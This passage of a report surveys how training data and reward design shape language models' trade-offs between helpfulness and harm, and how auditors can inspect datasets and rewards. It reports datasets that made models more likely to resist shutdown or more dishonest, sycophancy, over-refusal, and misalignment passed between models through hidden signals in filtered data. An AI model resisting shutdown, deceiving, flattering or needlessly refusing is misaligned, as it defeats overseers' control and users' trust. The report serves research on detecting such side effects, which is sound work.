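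They offer two explanations for why reinforcement learning caused more erosion with fewer examples. First, each example has a stronger effect because training optimises directly against a reward. Second, the reward models learned from human preferences that seldom take animals into account, so nothing rewarded the model for raising the subject, and some scores may have penalised it for doing so. The experiment tested neither explanation.

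The two methods also differed less in the amount of training than it seems. The reinforcement learning runs sampled three replies to each prompt, or 4,500 in total. The SFT runs stopped after at most 250 updates on 16 examples each, so they used at most 4,000 replies. Reinforcement learning made at least 375 updates with a batch size of four, but its learning rate was one tenth of SFT's.

Several other differences make the results hard to interpret:

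- The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, so the gap between helpfulness and coding may come from the scorers.
- Dolly contains errors and poorly written replies. After training on it, the model's score on the compassion test's control questions fell from 56% to 22%, and 2 of 20 sampled outputs were partly incoherent. Some of the lost compassion may be lost competence.
- Both reinforcement learning models scored about half as much as the SFT models on general moral reasoning. This suggests broad damage, not the loss of one value.
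- On the English moral reasoning questions, coding beat helpfulness by 25.5 points in one evaluation of the SFT models and by only 2.8 in another.

By contrast, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT at similar performance on a new task. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task, and Lambert reports that this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation. Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the original by training it on its own replies, whereas SFT can pull the model toward replies it would never have written.

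*Helpfulness Hurts* did not match its runs on performance or on KL divergence, so the findings do not directly conflict. They may also concern different processes. A model can lose a skill by drifting from its starting point, and staying close prevents this. If a reward model scores compassionate replies lower, reinforcement learning will reduce compassion even when the model stays fairly close to its starting point.

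### Which preference pairs cause a loss of general ability

Developers who set trade-offs by choosing training data can try to remove the examples that cause the most drift. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for features of preference pairs that predict a loss of general ability under DPO, and used them in a selection method called BALIGN.

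The best predictor was the reference margin, the difference between the starting model's average log-probability per token for the chosen reply and for the rejected one:

$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_r|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a reply. A large positive margin means the model already favours the chosen reply, so it has little to learn from the pair. DPO still pushes the model further towards that reply, because its loss measures change from the starting model and so begins at the same value for every pair. A large negative margin means training has to reverse a strong preference for the rejected reply. BALIGN penalises both, but for Llama it weights a positive margin three times as heavily as a negative one of the same size.

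The next feature is the difference in length between the two replies. Let $\bar r_c$ and $\bar r_r$ be the average change in log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected replies, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, and $\bar\ell$ the mean length. The quantity that DPO tries to increase, before multiplying by $\beta$, is then

$$m = \bar r\,\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big) + (\bar r_c - \bar r_r)\,\bar\ell.$$

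Suppose the chosen reply has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training makes every token in both replies about 1% more likely, $\bar r$ is 0.01 and $m$ rises by 3, although the model has learned nothing about which reply is better. The first term is zero when the replies are the same length.

The last feature is how much vocabulary a pair shares with general material such as mathematics and coding problems. The researchers expected pairs with more overlap to interfere with existing skills.

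To test the features, they divided the HH-RLHF pairs into fifths by each one and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each fifth. They measured the average loss on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, coding and mathematics, and the gain in how often the model gave the better reply of a held-out pair more probability. In percentage points:

| Feature | Ability lost: lowest-risk fifth | Ability lost: highest-risk fifth | Preference gain: lowest-risk fifth | Preference gain: highest-risk fifth |
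|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

The reference margin and the length difference predicted the loss of ability, though most of the loss associated with the margin came from the fifth of examples with the most extreme margins. Shared vocabulary predicted how little the model learned about preferences but not how much ability it lost, which is not what the interference argument implies.

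BALIGN adds the three risks together and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. Kim, Lian and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared the selection with the full data and with a random 5%:

| Model and target | Ability lost: all pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% | Preference gain: all pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
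| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

BALIGN prevented most of the loss, but so did choosing pairs at random, which accounts for 58% to 97% of the reduction. Training on 5% of the pairs takes about 50 updates instead of about 1,000, so the model has much less opportunity to drift. For Llama's harmlessness training, BALIGN's advantage over the random sample is 0.15 points, slightly more than the 0.12 points that solving one extra problem on the coding test would add to the average.

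The selection helped more with keeping the preference gain. When Qwen2.5 was trained for harmlessness, a random sample produced less than half the gain of the full data, while BALIGN's selection produced slightly more than the full data. A developer who has to limit the amount of training therefore has good reason to choose the pairs carefully.

BALIGN's evaluation covered only the five ability tests and the preference being trained. It did not measure flattery, honesty or over-refusal, or report whether the model trained for helpfulness became less harmless. That last omission matters because Bai and colleagues' reward models did worse than chance on one of these values after training mainly on the other.

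### The case for either method, and the missing tests

The evidence does not favour either method overall. *RL's Razor* made the fairest comparison, because it matched performance on the new task, and it found that reinforcement learning preserved existing abilities better. *Helpfulness Hurts* found that a value eroded more under reinforcement learning, but the runs differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the method. The GPT-4o and goblin episodes had no comparison group trained through data alone.

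The remedy for a side effect depends more on its cause than on whether the developer chose data or designed rewards. If the model has drifted, the developer can train for fewer steps, choose data closer to the model's own replies or raise $\beta$. In BALIGN's tests, a higher $\beta$ usually preserved more general ability, but the model learned preferences less well. If the training target itself rewards a fault, as user ratings can reward flattery, these measures reduce the fault only by reducing the intended gain as well. The developer then has to score the neglected quality or add examples that show it.

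A suitable test would have revealed each effect before release:

| Side effect | Test |
|---|---|
| Agreement with users' mistakes | Ask factual questions with and without a wrong answer suggested by the user, and compare with the previous model |
| Errors when users are upset | Add expressions of sadness to the same questions |
| Creature words | Compare word frequencies with the previous model's, with and without the personality prompt |
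| Lost compassion | Repeat the test from the earlier stage after each later stage, with control questions to detect a general decline |
| Lost general ability | Run standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics |

Typical benchmarks test only the last of these, and Ibrahim and colleagues' models mostly passed such tests. Earlier failures escaped notice for the same reason. Testing with safe prompts revealed the over-refusal caused by OpenAI's unbalanced labels, and scenarios with tools were needed to reveal what Anthropic's chat-only safety data had left out.

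Developers can run some checks on a reward before any training. OpenAI's goblin audit compared the scores of outputs with and without a feature, and a developer could likewise compare the scores of flattering and frank replies to the same question. The equivalent check on SFT data is to grade the example replies for qualities that weren't used to select them. Both checks require someone to think of the quality first. GPT-4o's expert testers had no sycophancy test to run, but some of them noticed that something was wrong when they talked to the model.

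## What an auditor can read in a dataset and in a reward

Choosing training data can seem more transparent than designing a reward, because anyone with the file can read the examples. An auditor can test this by checking whether a reward weight, a list of rules, a learned reward model and a dataset each show how much harm the developer accepted for a given amount of help.

### One question, four places to look

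To understand the trade-off a reward sets, an auditor needs the graders and $\beta$ as well as the weight. In the worked example, $r = h - \lambda c$ with $\lambda = 1$ means that the developer would give up one point of helpfulness to avoid one point of harm, but the size of a point depends on the graders. If a lenient grader halves every harm score, full answers to the car-thief request rise from 35% to 72%, even though the weight is still 1. With the original graders, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces full answers from 35% to 18%. Under Safe RLHF, which adjusts the penalty during training, the auditor also needs the final weight and the prompts that produced it.

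Written rules show which values take priority, but not how much of one is traded for another. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, generate preference labels from eight rules. A language model first records attributes of the prompt and the reply, such as the topic, whether the user wants a method, and whether the reply is a refusal. The rules then turn these attributes into a verdict on each reply, and the reply with the better verdict is labeled as preferred. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. An auditor can see from this list that an unjustified refusal ranks above harmful compliance.

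The rules also cannot produce a label that favours an outline of car thieves' methods over a full manual. Both give information and neither is a refusal, so they get the same verdict however the model classifies the prompt, and the method drops pairs with equal verdicts. A reader can work this out from the eight rules, but someone reading thousands of labels could easily overlook the missing comparison.

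A learned reward model contains no explicit weight or rule, and looking inside the network may not help much, since Tanwar and Atanasova found that helpfulness and harmlessness share many neurons. But an auditor can give the model replies to score. If the partial answer scores 0.2 higher than the full one, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that 55% of judges would prefer the partial answer. This result covers only one prompt, so the auditor has to repeat the test on many others.

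In a dataset, the auditor would have to estimate the same 55% by counting labels only on pairs in which one reply is more helpful and the other is safer. In the worked example, the partial answer became more common than the full one when the share of labellers who preferred it rose from 40% to 55%. With 40 comparable pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, as large as that rise. The auditor must also decide which requests count as comparable, because few datasets contain 40 questions about car theft.

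Reading a dataset is a good way to find bad examples, but a poor way to find the rate at which a developer trades one value for another. Chehbouni and colleagues found that few of the preferred replies in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data were acceptable, which they could not have learned from a reward's weights.

### Extracting priorities from preference labels

Researchers have built tools that summarise preference data automatically. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a dataset into written principles and uses AI annotators to test them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use a more statistical method with three steps:

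1. Turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into recurring features, then learns 32 features that describe these differences. On average, four are active in any one pair.
2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to describe the difference. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature's values.
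3. Estimate how each feature relates to the labels, allowing for length, since people often prefer longer replies.

The third step uses a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(a + b\,z + g\,\ell).$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for the pair and $\ell$ is the difference in length. The constants $a$, $b$ and $g$ are fitted to the labels, and $b$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning.

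The first two steps don't need labels, so a developer can run them before paying annotators. They show which preferences a dataset could measure. If none of the replies is a refusal, for example, the labels cannot reveal a preference about refusing.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. One was LMArena, which collects votes from a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. Some of the largest effects concern harmlessness:

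| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |

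Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred replies that deflected unethical requests, while LMArena's voters penalised refusals more than any other trait the method found. A developer who combined the two datasets would be training on conflicting preferences about whether a model should decline requests.

These figures show the direction of a preference, but not how much harm voters accepted in exchange for a given amount of help. The 31-point penalty is an average over every kind of refusal, and the features come from the replies alone, without the prompts. Movva and colleagues had to read the strongest examples to find that most were proper refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe answer.

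A feature's description can also mislead. In another dataset, Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. The examples suggested that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. The features also don't capture everything that drives the votes. On average, they achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance.

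The researchers then tested whether changing the labels would change what a model learns. They trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the LMArena votes, then repeated the training after reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%). Scores on the other sections barely changed.

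Only the labels differed between the two runs, so the new labels caused the improvement. But the better reward model still got more than half the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not train an assistant with it or report its effect on over-refusal. Reversing labels in favour of refusals could also make a reward model score needless refusals too highly, as happened with OpenAI's first set of human safety data.

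The same votes also rank chatbots on a public leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels for this ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50. The voters' tolerance for harm therefore affected the leaderboard as well as the models trained on the data.

### Labels with recorded reasons

An ordinary preference label records which reply was preferred, but not why. Lyu and Rahmani store the attributes, rules and ranking behind each label, so a program can recompute all 465 labels in their training set without calling the language model again. OpenAI's rule-based rewards use fitted weights instead of a fixed ranking.

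The stored attributes revealed a problem that an auditor could not have found from the labels alone. In an earlier version, the language model described the prompt again for each reply, and its two descriptions of the same prompt differed in 291 of 481 pairs. Using one description for both replies reversed 65 of the 465 labels. The researchers trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on the old and new labels. The over-refusal rate was 43.8% with the old labels and 40.8% with the new ones, and refusals of toxic requests did not detectably differ.

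A label may be wrong even if anyone can recompute it. On 200 prompts that human raters had also classified, the model's attributes matched the raters' most common answer 73% to 96% of the time, depending on the attribute. In 43 cases, the model labeled the user as wanting step-by-step instructions when the raters did not, and it never made the opposite mistake. On a sensitive topic, this error can make a refusal count as justified and an informative answer count as harmful. The model also labeled 36 prompts as having an educational purpose when the raters did not, which can make the labels favor answering.

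The model failed to classify eight prompts, all of them among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm. When two other language models described the prompts, 46 of the 465 labels reversed with one model and 40 with the other. Lyu and Rahmani have not tested whether these records help human auditors find more errors.

### Predicting what a dataset will do

An auditor who knows what the labels favour may still not know what a model will learn from them. Data attribution methods estimate how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes one training example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. It moved the model toward refusing violent scenes, as expected, but also toward refusing requests to describe religious and ethnic groups, and toward complying with requests about permission to use copyrighted work. The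 paper treats such findings as hypotheses to test by retraining.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 was found, after the model's release, to have increased dishonesty. They tested whether people could foresee such side effects by reading the data. Machine learning researchers looked at sets of about 150 examples and predicted which of eight behaviours training on each set would cause. The options included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and writing like someone from the nineteenth century. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers about 64 datasets.

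Most of the datasets caused more than one of the behaviours. Ye and colleagues therefore counted a prediction as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused, but they also reported how often people named the main one:

| Auditor | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the main behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
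| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

An auditor could have beaten the 63% without reading anything. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so giving that answer every time would have scored higher. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained many of its points by giving the common answer, though it named the main behaviour 57% of the time, which is far better than chance.

These results don't measure how well people can audit ordinary training data. Ye and colleagues studied datasets whose side effects are hard to foresee. The behaviours were often infrequent even after training, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again. The researchers spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each prediction. But they could choose from a list of eight behaviours, while a real auditor would not know what to look for.

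### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In some experiments, a model learns a trait that is not visible in its training examples. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how a trait can pass from a teacher model to a student model through data unrelated to it. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), gives the full results.

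In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the sequences, without the instruction about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on number sequences from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect.

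Harmful traits also passed to students from a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from this teacher's sequences. A student trained on the filtered sequences still gave misaligned replies to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The researchers also trained students on step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only solutions that were correct and that a language model judged harmless. This filter removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, but a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned replies about 8% of the time.

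The effect depended on the two models sharing a starting point. Number sequences from one type of model generally did not affect another type. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because both came from the same initial model.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and the teacher acquires a trait through a small change $\Delta$. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output with respect to its parameters. The teacher's output then shifts by about $J\Delta$. If the student learns to copy that output with a squared-error loss, its first step is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

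$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and almost always moves at least slightly toward it. A student with a different starting point has different derivatives, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The theorem covers only a single small step and does not predict how strong the trait will become.

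Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's parameters.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. After one version of the training, Qwen2.5 7B named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with an empty one. The rate before training was 8.9%. These tests covered simple preferences, not misalignment. The reason the effect was so strong in OpenAI's models also remains unclear, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

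If the effect occurs, reading the data is unlikely to reveal it. Cloud and colleagues inspected examples by hand, used language models as classifiers and put the examples into a model's prompt, but none reliably detected the trait. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o failed to find hidden biases even when it was told that traits can pass through unrelated data. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

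An auditor therefore needs to know both what each example contains and which model wrote it. This matters for setting trade-offs because developers often train one model on another's replies, as the Olmo team did when it took preferred replies from Qwen3 32B.

Reading a reward has a similar limitation. The reward for OpenAI's Nerdy personality was meant to encourage playfulness, and nobody reading its description would have expected goblins. Reading the dataset or the reward cannot replace testing the trained model.

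### Internal and public audits

An auditor inside the company, or an outside evaluator with the same access, can examine the labels, weights and graders and train small models to test a suspicion. The public can examine only what the company publishes, which has not depended on whether the company used training data or rewards. Chehbouni and colleagues could count bad replies because Anthropic had released HH-RLHF. Meta explained how it tuned Llama 3's safety mix but did not publish the proportions. OpenAI published the formula for safe-completions but not the graders, so outsiders cannot calculate what safety score an outline of car thieves' methods would get.

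Disclosure laws do little to fill these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for it. The template covers the types, size and sources of the data, including data used for fine-tuning and alignment. It has no field for a reward function, and a provider can complete it without revealing any preference labels.

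California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, lists 12 required disclosures, such as the sources of the data and the number of data points. Developers must also describe the types of data points, which for labelled data means the types of labels. A company may therefore have to disclose that it used preference labels, but not which replies were marked as preferred.

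Developers must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, according to *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*, a summary by another law firm, Alston & Bird. This is the requirement closest to a statement of priorities, but a sentence about making an assistant helpful and safe would probably satisfy it. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, notes that the act does not define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism. xAI has challenged the act in court as too vague, while OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to comply, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

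Both laws concern data, so they apply unequally to the two methods. A developer who makes a model more cautious by adding labelled pairs has to reflect those pairs in the summary, if only in general terms, but does not have to report raising a reward weight to get the same result.

### Records an auditor would need

A useful set of records depends on how the developer set the balance:

| Method | Records to keep |
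|---|---|
| Example replies for SFT | The prompts and replies; the model or person who wrote each reply; any instructions deleted before training; the replies that filters discarded, with the reasons |
| Preference pairs | Both replies; every annotator's label, including disagreements; the guidelines; any pairs dropped or relabelled; the loss weights and $\beta$ |
| Reward weights | The formula and weights; each grader's version and scale; $\beta$; for an adaptive penalty, its value throughout training |
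| Written rules | Each version of the rules; the grader's instructions and stored judgements; the fitted weights; the grader's agreement with humans on each rule |
| Learned reward model | The network itself; its training data; its scores on replies it was not trained on |

Deleted instructions, such as the extra passage behind some of Claude's training replies, matter because the finished examples don't show them.

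The methods would be easier to compare if the developer kept a fixed test set of several hundred sensitive prompts, each with a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal that people have graded for helpfulness and harm. An auditor can score these replies with a weighted formula, a set of rules or a learned reward model. To include a preference dataset, the auditor can first train a small reward model on it, as Movva and colleagues did with the LMArena votes. The auditor can then compare, across methods, how much more harmful a more helpful reply can be before it scores lower than a safer one.

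The auditor also needs copies of the model from each stage of training, whichever method was used. Olmo 3 Think 32B became far more likely to refuse harmful requests as its developers continued training it on the same data. An auditor would not have found this change by reading the dataset or the reward.
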